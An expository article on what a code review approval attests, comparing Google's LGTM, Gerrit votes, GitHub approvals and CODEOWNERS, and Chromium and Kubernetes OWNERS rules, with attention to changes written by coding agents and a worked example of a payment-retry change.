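# What a code review approval attests, from "looks good to me" to owner sign-off

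## What is a code review approval, and what can it be taken to say?

In a code review, someone other than the author examines a software change (a set of edits proposed as one unit), usually before the team merges it into its shared code. An approval is a reviewer's recorded statement that the team may merge the change. Reviewers customarily write "looks good to me", or LGTM, and many teams merge nothing without an approval.

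People agree less about what they learn from an approval. They may conclude that the approver read the change, or understood it, or would vouch for it, or will answer for it when it breaks. A team whose members write all their own code can leave this vague at fairly little cost, since the author at least knows what the code does. Coding agents, AI systems that read a codebase, edit its files and run its tests, have raised the cost. At the AI company Anthropic, according to Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, the company's model Claude writes about 80% of the merged code, while engineers keep the final approval. Few organisations have settled what such an approval involves. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, of whom only 14% said that their organisation had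 clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. (A vendor of AI review tools sponsored the survey, which is a reason to hold the number loosely.)

### One change, from first edit to merge

Google has published a step-by-step account of its code review process, and the outline is much the same elsewhere. The author edits files in a private copy of the codebase, then uploads the result with a description of what the change does and why. The review tool compares the upload with the existing code and shows, line by line, what the change adds and removes. Reviewers normally read this display, called the diff. A function in another directory that depends on the old behaviour does not appear in the diff, so the reviewer has to know to look for it.

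Automated tests come next. Google runs them, along with style checkers, when the author sends the change out, and the tool can reject a failing change before a colleague spends time on it. Reviewers then comment on particular lines, either to give information or to raise something the author must answer. The author replies and uploads a revised version, and this may repeat several times. On GitHub, a code-hosting site where a proposed change is called a "pull request", a reviewer can mark each file as "Viewed" to collapse it. The reviewer finishes by choosing Comment, Approve or Request changes.

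At Google, the author merges an approved change once the outstanding comments are settled and any further approvals are in. Under GitLab's *Code Review Guidelines*, which govern work on another widely used code-hosting product, the change goes from the first reviewer to a second person, who reviews it again and merges it.

An approval applies to one version of the change. If the author adds to the change afterwards, the platform can discard the approval and require a new one. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks of development at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. In under three weeks, GitHub discarded 106 approvals there for this reason, on 84 of 332 pull requests.

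The review stays on file after the merge. Google's engineers look up old reviews to find out when a pattern entered the code and what its author was thinking, so people can read an approval years after it was given.

### Who does what

The author writes the change, the submitter puts it forward for review, and a reviewer examines it. An owner is someone the team lists as responsible for the files the change touches, often in a file named OWNERS or CODEOWNERS. A maintainer looks after all or part of a project and decides what enters it.

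These are roles, and one person can fill several. The author was so often also the submitter that there was seldom reason to distinguish them. The same engineer usually answered the reviewer's questions too, and was the obvious person to ask when the code caused problems a month later.

Review relies on the author's own confidence in the change more than an approval shows. Under GitLab's rules, before asking for approval, an author should be confident that the change solves its problem and has no remaining bugs, logical errors or known vulnerabilities. The reviewer approves when confident that the change meets all requirements, and maintainers are responsible for the overall health of the codebase. The reviewer's confidence is therefore a second opinion, after that of the author who wrote the code.

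A coding agent removes that person, or at least moves them further from the change. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that takes a request in ordinary language, searches the codebase, makes a plan, edits files on a branch (a separate line of work that leaves the shared code untouched) and runs the tests, in sessions of at most 59 minutes. The result is an agent-written change, no matter who submits it.

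The change can reach review in two ways. A person may inspect the diff on the branch, ask for alterations and then open the pull request, an option GitHub introduced in March 2026 (*Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). Alternatively, the agent may open the pull request itself, because the prompt included that instruction or because an automation started it on a schedule. An automation can also start the agent in response to an event, such as a new bug report, so the agent may produce a change that nobody on the team specifically asked for.

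| Job | When a person writes the change | When an agent writes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the change should do | The author, or whoever set the task | Whoever prompts the agent or sets up the automation |
| Writing the code | The author | The agent |
| Submitting it | The author | A person or the agent |
| Answering review comments | The author | The agent, the submitter or both |
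| Approving it | A colleague, an owner | A colleague, an owner, perhaps after an agent has read the diff for them |
| Merging it | The author or a maintainer | A person, or an agent or script acting through a person's account |
| Explaining it later | The author | Whoever understood it, if anyone did |

How people and agents divide the work depends on the tool. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) traced 29,585 pull requests, nearly all from mid-2025, from the first recorded edit to merge or closure. An agent's account made the first edit at least 96% of the time with Cursor, Devin and GitHub's Copilot, while a person's account made it at least 95.6% of the time with OpenAI's tools and Claude Code. People performed almost all merges. Automated accounts performed only 54, or 0.24% of the total, and a person had already completed a review in 33 of these.

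But the study identifies actors by their accounts, and an account doesn't always show who acted. At Bashi AI, no agent had its own GitHub account. Agents opened, approved and merged pull requests through the technical lead's login, so GitHub attributed all these actions to the lead. Some of the contrast between tools may therefore come from whose login each tool uses.

GitHub tries to keep the roles of author and reviewer separate for its own agent, Copilot. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the person who asked Copilot for a change may approve it, but that approval does not count towards the number a project requires. The rule treats the requester almost as an author, even though they may not have written any of the code.

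### The four claims

A team may take an approval to make any of four claims on the approver's behalf:

1. I read it.
2. I understood it.
3. I vouch that it is correct.
4. I accept responsibility for it.

Reading means going through the whole diff. Understanding means being able to explain what the code does and why it does it that way, well enough to predict its behaviour in a case the description leaves out. Vouching for the code means giving one's word that it does what it should, which requires comparing it with something outside the code, such as a specification or the real behaviour of the system it interacts with. Accepting responsibility means agreeing to deal with what happens afterwards, by answering questions about the code, making sure someone repairs it, or taking the blame.

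Each of these claims can be true of an approver without the next one being true. A person can read every line of a contract without understanding it. A reviewer can follow every step of a tax calculation without checking that it uses this year's rate. And a cryptographer on loan from another department can test an encryption routine thoroughly, vouch for it with good reason, and then have no further involvement with it.

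The higher claims on the ladder don't imply the lower ones either. A head of department accepts responsibility every week for code they have not read. A reviewer may vouch for a change on the strength of its test results. One engineer at Bashi AI told Manji that review agents read the diff and draft the review, and the engineer then checks their findings and decides. In that case, a human decides whether to approve the change but has only partly read it. We therefore learn little about the other three claims from knowing that an approver could truthfully make one of them.

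Organisations also disagree about which of the claims matters. Wang (2026) explains in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that Anthropic's Claude Code team regards "did a human read the code?" as an imprecise proxy for what could go wrong with a change and which check, automated or human, would catch it. The aim is therefore correctness, and human reading is one of several means to it. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* holds the developer who presses "Merge" accountable, and tells developers that they are responsible for any code they commit, whether or not an AI system generated it. Google, by contrast, tells authors that a change belongs to the team and that once it is in the codebase "it is no longer yours". The two positions are compatible if GitHub means that developers must answer for their decisions and Google means that they should not be possessive about their code,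 but neither establishes what the approver is responsible for, as distinct from the author or the person who merges. Chung and Hassan separate endorsement, the acceptance of a particular change, from accountability for the code once it is in. They point out that a team can remain accountable for code that no person clearly approved.

### Permission to merge

Permission to merge is an act, so unlike the four claims, it cannot be false, though it may be hasty or come from someone without the authority to give it. Approval systems combine claims and permission in different proportions. GitHub defines Approve as a signal that the changes "are ready to merge" and does not mention reading or understanding them. Google calls LGTM a permissions "bit", a switch that allows the author to proceed, though it also attaches a meaning to the words. The Linux kernel project has reviewers add different tags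 to a change for different acts.

Gerrit, a review tool that Google uses mainly for its open-source projects, separates opinion from permission. A reviewer who votes +1 thinks the code looks right but lacks the final say. A reviewer who votes +2 has basically the same opinion and also has the final say, and only a +2 enables the merge. A score of 0 can mean either that the reviewer never tried to review the change or that they glanced over it without forming a view.

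When a system records only permission to merge, whatever else the reviewer meant can get lost. In October 2026 an engineer at Bashi AI approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through the technical lead's account without the fix. Reviewers at Google also give an LGTM on the understanding that the author will address their comments before merging. That works if whoever merges reads the comments and respects them, but not if a script merges changes by counting approvals. The reviewer's effort can also go unrecorded. In the event logs that Chung and Hassan used, an LGTM after thirty seconds looks the same as a thorough review.

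### An example: retrying failed payments

Suppose a company runs a payment service that charges its customers' cards. Some charges fail for temporary reasons, such as a slow reply from the bank, and the company wants the service to retry them. An engineer gives the task to a coding agent, which writes a 600-line change across three directories. These hold the code that communicates with the bank, the scheduler that decides when to retry, and the ledger that records what each customer has paid. The agent also writes tests, and they pass. The engineer submits the change, a colleague approves it with "LGTM", and a listed owner of all three directories approves it too. The engineer then merges it.

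A change of this size is large by older standards but no longer unusual. Google's guidance describes a "small" change as about 200 lines. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found a median of 71 lines for pull requests written by people and 302 for one large group written by agents. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, cites an analysis in which AI tools were associated with a 64% increase in median pull request size.

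The danger in the change is that a bank may take the money but fail to report it, so a second attempt charges the customer twice. The usual defence is to send the same identifier with every attempt at a given payment, so that the bank can recognise a repeat. A single line of the 600 may determine whether the agent's code does this. Even if it does, the protection depends on how the bank treats repeats, which the diff doesn't show. If the agent's tests use a simulated bank that always reports what it did, they will pass whether or not the code prevents double charges.

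The diff, the test results and two approvals remain on file. Each approval includes an account name, a time and the version it applies to. Three people might consult this record for different purposes.

A teammate about to build a refund feature on top of the retry code will probably infer that two people read the change and found it sound. The teammate may also infer that two people nearby can now explain how retries work. That second inference is natural, since Houck argues that review has always served to spread knowledge through a team as well as to find defects. But it is risky here, because only 26% of respondents in the survey Kerner reports were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

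Companies that hold confidential data often undergo a SOC 2 audit, in which an auditor examines their controls, including whether they authorise, test and approve changes in an orderly way. The auditor will ask who approved the payment change, whether they approved the version that went in, and whether the tests passed beforehand. The approvers must have been people with the authority to decide, which the auditor is likely to infer from the account names, but they need not have understood retries. Manji expects auditors to read approvals this way, including those that an agent submitted through a person's login, though no auditor has yet examined Bashi AI's evidence.

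A year later, a customer complains of a double charge. The engineer assigned to fix it traces the fault to a line that creates a new identifier for each attempt, and from there finds the review and three names. The engineer wants to know whether the line is a mistake or a deliberate workaround for some quirk of the bank's system, and will infer that one of the three knows. The agent's working notes might help, if anyone kept them, but Claude Code, the agent that Bashi AI uses, deletes its session transcripts after about 30 days. That leaves the submitter, who described the task; the colleague, who wrote only "LGTM"; and the owner, who may have approved because the tests had passed and the colleague had already said yes.

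## What does "looks good to me" assert?

If the colleague who wrote "LGTM" on the retry change had worked at Google, the engineer tracing the double charge could have looked up what it was supposed to mean. *Software Engineering at Google* describes the company's review process, and Google has also published its guide for reviewers. The documentation for Gerrit and GitHub explains their approval buttons more briefly. Most of these definitions are narrower than the everyday sense of "looks good to me".

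### Google's three approvals

A change at Google needs three kinds of approval. The LGTM comes from another engineer, often a teammate, who checks that the code is appropriate and does what its author claims. An owner of the directory has to agree that the code belongs there. Someone with "readability" in the programming language has to confirm that the code follows Google's style and best practices for that language. Engineers earn readability through training, one language at a time.

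The LGTM must come from someone other than the author, but the author can supply the owner and readability approvals. A tech lead who owns the directory and has readability needs only an LGTM from another engineer. An intern making the same edit also needs approval from an owner and someone with readability. In most reviews, one colleague gives all three approvals, so they often reflect a single person's opinion.

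When the roles are split, the author usually gets the LGTM before going to the owner. Google lets the owner focus on whether the change belongs in that part of the codebase and leaves the line-by-line checking to the first reviewer. The owner can approve after quickly checking that the first reviewer was diligent. So the teammate who saw two approvals on the retry change and concluded that two people had read it closely would be wrong even if everyone had followed Google's rules.

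According to Google, an engineer who marks a change LGTM as its first reviewer is saying that the code "does what it says and that it is understandable". Both claims are more limited than they look.

A reviewer who says a change "does what it says" is claiming that the code matches the author's description. Suppose the description of the retry change reads "retries failed charges up to three times, an hour apart". If the code does exactly that, the reviewer's claim is true, but customers can still pay twice when a bank takes the money and fails to report it, a case the description doesn't mention. If the agent wrote both the code and the description, anything it misunderstood will be wrong in both, and comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

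"Understandable" describes the code, and only indirectly the reviewer. Google considers understandability more important than correctness because people read code many more times than they write it. The reviewer serves as a test reader, often the first person other than the author to see the change. Google advises authors to treat any question about comprehension as valid, since later readers will have the same question. An LGTM is therefore decent evidence that one competent person could follow the code at the time of the review, but not that this person will remember how it works a year later.

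### Better code, not perfect code

Under Google's reviewer guide, reviewers should favour approving a change once it "definitely improves the overall code health of the system", even if the change is imperfect. Google ranks this rule above all its other review guidelines. The guide names maintainability, readability and understandability as qualities of code health, but includes no measure of it.

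The rule is a compromise, because engineers stop making improvements if reviewers demand perfection, but the codebase gradually gets worse if reviewers approve changes too easily, usually when a team is short of time. A reviewer therefore marks minor points "Nit", meaning that the author may ignore them, but insists that the author clean up any new complexity before the merge, because in Google's experience authors who promise to do it later seldom do. A reviewer may also reject a well-designed change that adds a feature nobody wants.

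This standard compares the codebase after the change with the codebase before it. A reviewer can therefore approve code they would have written differently, or code with small flaws that they pointed out and the author left alone. Approval doesn't mean that the reviewer found nothing wrong.

The reviewer also doesn't guarantee that the code is free of bugs. Google mostly expects authors to have tested their changes before review. The reviewer thinks about unusual cases and looks for bugs that can be found by reading the code. Running the change is optional, though Google recommends checking the behaviour when users will see the difference. The guide is stricter about tests, because a person must make sure that they would fail if the code broke, since "tests do not test themselves". A reviewer who took that seriously on the retry change would ask what the simulated bank does when a reply goes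 missing, and might well catch the double charge. The guide thus sets a higher standard for review than the one-line definition of LGTM does.

Google sets a lower standard for emergencies, such as a small change that fixes a serious fault in a live product or closes a major security hole. It tells reviewers to focus on speed and on whether the change resolves the emergency, then to review the change more thoroughly afterwards. A Friday afternoon or a manager's soft deadline does not count as an emergency. An LGTM given under these rules is a much weaker statement about the code than an ordinary one, though the wording is the same.

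The public version of the guide seems to be frozen. gu-log (2026), a blog, reports that GitHub shows the guide's repository as archived, and so read-only, since 21 November 2025. This is consistent with March 2025 data from Ecosyste.ms, an index of software repositories, which show the repository still open and last edited in September 2024. Google's engineers may or may not still follow these rules, and the archived text will not include any rules Google has adopted since then for agent-written changes.

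### How much must the reviewer read?

Google's basic rule is that reviewers look at every line they are assigned and understand what all the code is doing. They may sometimes skim data files, generated code and large data structures. They must not skim a "human-written class, function, or block of code" and assume that the contents are fine.

It would be a mistake for a reviewer to skim the agent's 600 lines as generated code, although those words, read literally, would allow it. Google's leniency towards machine output depends on someone having examined the tool that produced it. The guide accepts a large change from an automatic refactoring tool if the reviewer trusts the tool completely, and the reviewer then only confirms that the change is wanted. *Software Engineering at Google* describes a similar arrangement for edits that a tool makes across the whole codebase. Designated reviewers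 approve the low-risk changes. Engineers on the affected teams may review changes that are riskier or need local knowledge, but Google asks them to raise only problems specific to their own code. Others have already reviewed the process that generates the edits, and the person running the tool may have hundreds of changes in progress and could not answer general questions on each.

A coding agent that writes a retry scheduler from a short prompt has had no comparable vetting for that task. Its design decisions are new, and no one can check them before seeing the diff. The rule's purpose therefore applies to agent-written code as it does to human-written code, even if the rule's wording suggests otherwise.

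A reviewer may also be asked to look at only part of a change, such as certain files or its security. Google asks that reviewer to note in a comment which parts they reviewed, and generally prefers that they give the LGTM with that comment, as in "LGTM for the database part". They can instead wait until other reviewers have covered the rest before giving the LGTM, as long as they say they are waiting. Someone who understands the code but isn't qualified to judge, for instance, its handling of private data should make sure that a qualified reviewer is on the change.

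When a reviewer approves only part of a change, the comment states the limits of that approval, but a rule that only counts approvals doesn't account for them. Google requires only one LGTM by default. If a database specialist approves only the ledger code in the retry change and nobody else gives an LGTM, the change meets that requirement. Unless an attentive owner notices the gap, no reviewer will have read the scheduler.

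### Gerrit's votes and GitHub's review states

According to Gerrit's *Review Labels*, the Android Open Source Project invented the Code-Review vote to mean "I read the code and it seems reasonably correct". An approval in this sense asserts that the reviewer read the code and, more tentatively, that the code is correct. But Gerrit also lets projects give the vote any meaning they like, so an outsider who finds a +2 needs to know which project it came from.

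As the previous section explained, +1 and +2 differ in authority. Gerrit's documentation briefly links that authority to responsibility. It describes −1 as a vote often used by contributors who dislike a change but "aren't responsible for the project long-term" and so lack the final say. People who can vote +2 presumably are responsible for the project long-term.

By default, Gerrit allows a change to be merged with one +2 and no −2, even if several reviewers voted −1. A −1 means that the reviewer would prefer not to merge the change as it stands but can live with it if someone else accepts it. Gerrit doesn't add votes up, so two +1 votes are not enough. Later readers can therefore tell from a +2 that one authorised person agreed, but not whether anyone else did.

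Projects can also separate different kinds of approval. Many use a second label, Verified, to record whether the code compiles and passes basic tests, and a testing tool often casts that vote. Projects can define further labels with their own voters; Gerrit's example is a copyright check that must pass before the merge. A team could add a similar label for database changes. The specialist's approval would then cover only the database code, and the scheduler code would still need a separate vote.

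GitHub has three review states, with no degrees of approval. Comment gives feedback without a verdict, Request changes flags problems the author should address before merging, and Approve signals that the change is ready. In GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, the reviewer reviews the changes and then selects Approve "to approve merging" them, but the reviewer decides what counts as reviewing.

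GitHub also makes the distinction that Gerrit draws between +1 and +2, but through permissions. Anyone who can read a repository can review its pull requests. GitHub's *About protected branches*, which covers branches with special merge conditions, explains that required approvals must come from people with write permission. A passing contributor and a long-standing maintainer choose the same word, so a later reader has to check what permissions each had at the time.

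Objections carry less weight on GitHub than in Gerrit. GitHub calls a "Request changes" review "purely informational" in its general instructions, although it blocks the merge on a branch with required reviews. If the objector is unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss the objection. In Gerrit, a −2 stands until the reviewer who cast it changes it.

### When the code changes after approval

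When a reviewer approves a pull request, GitHub records the state of the diff, which it defines as "the set of changes that the reviewer approved". If the project has chosen to dismiss stale approvals, any later edit that alters the diff removes the approval, and someone must approve again. Without this setting, an approval can remain on a pull request containing code that the approver never saw. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends dismissing stale approvals because an attacker could otherwise add dangerous code just before the merge.

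As a compromise for changes with many reviewers, a GitHub project can keep older approvals but require that the latest edits be approved by someone other than the person who made them. Reviewers then don't have to start again after each correction. But the final reviewer may have looked mainly at the latest edits, while the others approved earlier versions, so nobody may have read and approved the whole change in its final form. GitHub considers dismissing the older approvals safer for teams worried about someone slipping new content into an approved pull request.

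GitHub approvals from before June 2023 deserve extra caution. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) explains that the platform had until then pooled approvals from separate pull requests if they contained the same commit and targeted the same branch. A branch that required review could therefore accept a change without an approved pull request. A user could also add unreviewed edits to a merge they prepared on their own computer. GitHub fixed both problems and described the fixes as changes to "what it means for a pull request to be 'approved'".

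In Gerrit, a Code-Review vote by default survives when the author moves an identical diff onto a newer version of the codebase without conflicts, but lapses if the author rewrites the change's description. A Verified vote, which records test results, usually lapses when the underlying codebase moves and survives a new description. These settings make sense if the reviewer judged the edit and the reasons given for it, while the tests checked the whole codebase with the edit included. A +2 Code-Review vote therefore doesn't guarantee that the edit still works once the code around it has changed.

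Projects can loosen these rules with an optional condition that carries votes forward whenever the new version touches the same list of files, regardless of what has changed inside them. With that setting, a +2 on the retry change could remain after someone rewrites the line that creates the payment identifier. A reviewer who finds the double-charge bug the day after the merge cannot withdraw the +2, because Gerrit lets reviewers raise their votes after a merge but never lower them. This restriction is meant to avoid the false impression that a late vote could affect what has already happened.

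Google allows a reviewer to give an LGTM with comments still open if the remaining points are minor and optional, or if the reviewer is confident that the developer will address them properly. It asks the reviewer to specify which reason applies when it isn't obvious. An LGTM given for the second reason is partly a judgement about the developer, because the merged version may contain edits that the reviewer hasn't seen. For an agent-written change, the reviewer would need the same confidence in whoever makes the edits, which may be the agent.

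### Why engineers at Google reviewed

Google's rules emphasise readable code, and the available evidence suggests that its engineers wanted the same from review. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews with 12 people at Google, a survey of about 44 more and the logs of 9 million reviewed changes. The interviews and survey covered few people for a company of Google's size, so the study is better evidence of what reviewers did than of what they thought. Reid's reading notes on the study, also titled *Modern code review*, report that catching bugs was an important motive but that other aims, starting with norms, were much more important. *Critique*, a later chapter on Google's review tool by Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs, gives the main goal of review as making the codebase more readable and maintainable.

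Engineers also expected to learn from each other. Google says reviewers share their knowledge of an area with the author and pick up new techniques in return. It adds that authors take more care when they know a colleague will read their work, since they may be tempted to put off writing missing tests if nobody will ask about them.

Drawing on the 2018 study, Google reports that about 35% of changes touched a single file, most had exactly one reviewer, and authors could expect a first response within about a day. In that setting, an LGTM usually covered a small change by someone who could explain it. The definition was written for those two conditions, and a 600-line change from an agent meets neither.

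### Which of the four claims do the rules make?

Responsibility, the fourth claim, is the hardest to attribute to an approval. Google gives reviewers a narrower responsibility than that claim describes. It tells them they have "ownership and responsibility over the code they are reviewing" to explain why they should keep the codebase consistent and maintainable, and it leaves the developer to fix a change under review. The only duty Google gives the reviewer after the merge is a second, more thorough review of emergency changes.

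| Approval | I read it | I understood it | I vouch that it is correct | I accept responsibility for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: LGTM | Stated, with exceptions for generated code and partial reviews | Stated | Stated in part: the code does what its author claims | Stated for the review; after the merge, left out except for a second look at emergency changes |
| Google: owner approval | Left out: the owner need not study each line | Implied, as far as judging the fit requires | Left out: the owner relies on the first reviewer | Implied by the owner's role |
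| Google: readability | Implied | Implied for style and complexity | Left out | Left out |
| Gerrit: +2, in its original sense | Stated | Implied | Stated with a hedge: "reasonably correct" | Implied by having the final say |
| GitHub: Approve | Implied by the instructions | Left out | Implied by "ready to merge" | Left out |

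## What does an owner commit to by approving?

An owner's approval comes closest to the fourth claim, accepting responsibility, because a file in the codebase names the owner as responsible for the code. Software uses that file to decide who must approve a change. Since people also use it to find out who looks after the code, they may assume that an owner who approves a change has agreed to look after the changed code.

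Systems that require owner approval work in much the same way. They list the files a change touches, look up each file's owners, and block the merge unless at least one owner of each file has approved. They differ mostly in how they look up owners, and a small difference there can determine whether a change needs approval from three specialists or from any one engineer.

### OWNERS files in Chromium

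Many directories in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, contain a file named OWNERS that lists the email addresses of people qualified to review changes there. Chromium's *Code Reviews* policy lets any committer (a contributor with the right to approve and merge changes) review a change, but it also requires a positive review from an owner of each directory the change touches. An owner who writes a change in their own directory can ask any suitable committer to review it.

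To find who can approve an edit to a file, the software collects the owners listed in that file's directory and in every directory above it, so someone listed near the top of the codebase can approve changes almost anywhere below. Chromium prefers authors to choose the most specific owner, since people higher up may know the code less well, but the software does not enforce this preference. A comment in one high-level Chromium OWNERS file calls its list "a last resort".

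Three instructions alter the result:

- `per-file` adds owners for files whose names match a pattern.
- `set noparent` stops inheritance, so that only the people listed at that point count. Chromium reserves it for a short list of purposes, including project governance, third-party code, security and privacy.
- `*` makes every committer an owner.

Chromium combines the first two instructions so that only its security owners can approve changes to the files that define messages between parts of the browser. The third instruction instead widens who can approve. In one directory, Chromium lets any committer approve edits to certain build files, and it lists an automated account as an owner of the file that holds the version number. Many OWNERS files in Fuchsia, Google's operating-system project, contain a `*`, so an owner's approval there means only that someone approved the change.

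### CODEOWNERS files on GitHub

GitHub added code owners in 2017 because it wasn't always clear who should review a file. The feature automatically requested reviews from the right people (GitHub, *Introducing code owners*, 2017).

A project on GitHub has one CODEOWNERS file for each branch, rather than one for each directory. Each line contains a pattern, such as `/docs/` or `*.js`, followed by the users or teams who own the matching files. If several lines match a file, only the last one applies, according to GitHub's *About code owners*. This is the main difference from Chromium, where a match higher up the directory tree adds owners.

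When one line of a CODEOWNERS file names several owners, GitHub requests a review from all of them but needs approval from only one. Vercel, a web-hosting company, lists two teams on one line in a tutorial and wrongly says that both must approve.

A line in the CODEOWNERS file can also name no owner, in which case anyone with write access can approve changes to the matching files. Mistakes may have a similar effect, because GitHub skips a line with invalid syntax and assigns no owner if the named team doesn't exist or lacks write access. GitHub highlights syntax errors when someone opens CODEOWNERS, but a team may not open it for months.

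By itself, a CODEOWNERS file only triggers review requests. An owner's approval is required if an administrator turns on "Require review from Code Owners" for the branch. Without that setting, the owner can ignore the request and the author can merge with someone else's approval, or with none if the project requires none. A later reader therefore can't conclude from the file alone that an owner had to approve anything.

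GitHub applies the version of CODEOWNERS on the branch that will receive the change. If a coding agent edits the file in its own pull request, the edit changes who must approve later pull requests but not that one. GitHub therefore advises projects to name an owner for the CODEOWNERS file itself.

### Who must approve the retry change?

Suppose the payment company has turned on the code-owner setting and has this file:

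```
*             @payco/engineers
/bank/        @payco/bank-links
/scheduler/   @payco/platform
/ledger/      @payco/ledger @payco/finance
```

The agent's change touches all three directories. Each file in it matches two lines, and the later line decides.

| File in the change | Matching lines | Whose approval counts |
|---|---|---|
| `bank/charge.py` | `*` and `/bank/` | Anyone in bank-links |
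| `scheduler/retry.py` | `*` and `/scheduler/` | Anyone in platform |
| `ledger/payments.py` | `*` and `/ledger/` | Anyone in ledger or finance |

The change needs approval from three teams, but one engineer who belonged to bank-links, platform and ledger could approve for all of them, just as a single owner covered all three directories in the original story. GitHub would then record one approval for the whole pull request and would not show which directories the engineer had thought about. The line for `/bank/` does the most to guard against the double charge, because the people who maintain the connection to the bank are the most likely to know how it treats repeated requests.

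Now suppose someone adds the line `*.py @payco/engineers` at the bottom to make sure that Python changes always reach somebody. All the files in the table end in `.py`, so the new line overrides the three directory lines, and one approval from any engineer satisfies the owner requirement. The directory lines still appear to protect those files. Moving the new line to the top would make the directory lines take effect again. After a comparable edit, Chromium's system would keep the specialists as owners but add other engineers, and the author would still need approval from only one of them.

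A large team weakens the gate even when the order is correct. If the company replaces the three specialist teams with `@payco/payments`, which has sixty members, any of them can approve for all three directories. The colleague who wrote "LGTM" is probably a member, in which case that approval also meets the owner requirement and the gate adds nothing to ordinary review.

A ledger engineer's approval is enough to satisfy the `/ledger/` line, though the company may have listed finance because it wanted finance to agree to any change in how the ledger records payments. To make both teams' approval mandatory, the company would need a newer rule that requires a set number of approvals from named teams for particular paths, described in GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025). GitHub later added a way to exclude paths from the rule (*Required reviewer rule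 is now generally available*, 2026). GitHub fairly describes CODEOWNERS as the way to define ownership and the newer rule as the way to enforce policy.

### Kubernetes' two commands

Even a well-ordered file does not specify what the owner should judge. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, separates two judgements that a GitHub approval combines. Its developers work on GitHub, but their own OWNERS files list reviewers and approvers separately.

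Under Kubernetes' *OWNERS Files* guide, a reviewer checks the code's quality, correctness and style, then types `/lgtm`. An approver considers whether the project should accept the change, then types `/approve`. The approver's review covers how the change depends on other features, whether it will work with earlier and later versions, and how it defines the commands and settings that users will rely on. Each change needs approval from an approver in every relevant OWNERS file. An automated system merges the change once it has the `/lgtm` and the required approvals, the tests pass, and nothing else blocks it.

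The documentation for Prow, the automation that handles these commands, makes reviewers responsible for the more thorough review, including implementation details. The original design, Kubernetes' *Owners files*, required owners to approve changes but not necessarily to do the first review. An approver can therefore follow the process without having studied every line.

Authors can't give their own changes an `/lgtm`, but they can `/approve` them if they are listed as approvers. An `/approve` is therefore consent on behalf of part of the project, and may not involve a second person. On the retry change, a reviewer would ask whether the code could charge a customer twice. An approver would ask whether other features that read the ledger would still work if one payment had several attempts, and whether the company wants the scheduler to handle retries.

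In practice the commands are not fully separate, because the system also treats an approver's `/lgtm` as an `/approve`. *Decouple /lgtm and /approve* (Srinivas, 2018) proposed ending this. Owners at the top of the codebase sometimes wanted to say that a change looked good but that the author should get approval from others, and the software merged it anyway. The guide lists this behaviour among the "quirks" it discourages and recommends typing both commands. If an approver typed only `/lgtm`, a later reader can't tell whether they considered the second question.

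### The duties of an owner

Owners' written duties cover more than the approval commands express. Chromium expects an owner to have been a committer for at least three months, to have made a substantial number of non-trivial changes to the directory, and to have worked on it or reviewed changes to it in the last ninety days. Owners should also have time to review promptly. Given these requirements, one can reasonably assume that an owner knows the code in general, but not that they have studied a particular change.

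Under Chromium's current policy, owners also have a duty after the merge. The project assigns them the security issues in their area and expects them to investigate and fix these within its deadlines. An older version of Chromium's *Code Reviews* does not include this duty. Individual teams can add their own terms. For example, Chromium's *Expectations for chrome/browser/web_applications/OWNERS* calls ownership "an extra responsibility" and expects owners to direct questions about sensitive areas to the right specialists. An earlier Fuchsia guide says a file with only one owner may be a sign that someone else should learn the code well enough to approve changes and answer questions about it.

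Google ties the duty more closely to approval. Owners there are supposed to ask whether the code will be easy to maintain, whether it adds to the team's technical debt (the future work that today's shortcuts create), and "Do we have the expertise to maintain it within our team?" An owner who considers the last question honestly and approves is at least predicting that the team can maintain the code. Google also wants new code to have owners from the start, and the first review in a new project often covers only an OWNERS file.

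### A commitment or only a permission?

Under Chromium's policy, approving a change doesn't commit an owner to anything beyond what the other owners owe. A security issue goes to the owners of the affected area, including those who didn't approve the faulty change and those who joined the list afterwards. This duty and the authority to approve changes both come with being on the list.

A person can also have an owner's authority without much of the duty. Where an OWNERS file contains a `*`, a committer who has never worked on the directory can give owner approval, but it would be odd to infer that every committer has promised to maintain it. GitHub describes code owners as the people "responsible for code", but its instructions for them cover files, patterns and permissions, and don't mention any work after a merge. Any duty to do such work has to come from an agreement within the team.

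Chromium attaches one explicit responsibility to an act of approval. Release managers and a few other groups can set a label called Owners-Override to bypass the owner requirement for limited purposes. Whoever sets it is responsible for confirming that "every file (and line)" has had appropriate review. This responsibility covers the review that has already taken place and doesn't assign anyone to repair the code later.

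An owner in Chromium or Kubernetes can lose the role by neglecting it, but neither project sets a penalty for approving a particular change that later fails. Chromium may remove an owner who fails to meet its expectations for more than a quarter, normally after four weeks' notice, and a script regularly removes inactive owners. Kubernetes counts people as inactive if they have fewer than ten recorded contributions in a year. It moves inactive approvers to an "emeritus" list, so they can no longer approve changes but others can still find them and ask for advice.

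So an owner's approval is best read as permission from someone who may already be committed to maintaining the code. This helps the engineer tracing the double charge, because even if the person who approved the retry change has left the company, the bank-links team still has to deal with the fault if it really maintains that directory. The engineer can use the current list of owners to find help and the old review to find out who decided.

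Both depend on accurate records. GitHub's *How we organize and get things done with SERVICEOWNERS* (2023) describes how the company generates the CODEOWNERS file for its own code from a separate record of which team maintains each service, so changing a service's maintainer means editing one line. If a company wrote its CODEOWNERS file only to route review requests, a listed team may never have agreed to maintain anything. Team names also don't show when members change. Kubernetes lists the members of its groups in a file in its codebase because the public can't audit changes to GitHub teams.

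### Ownership and defects

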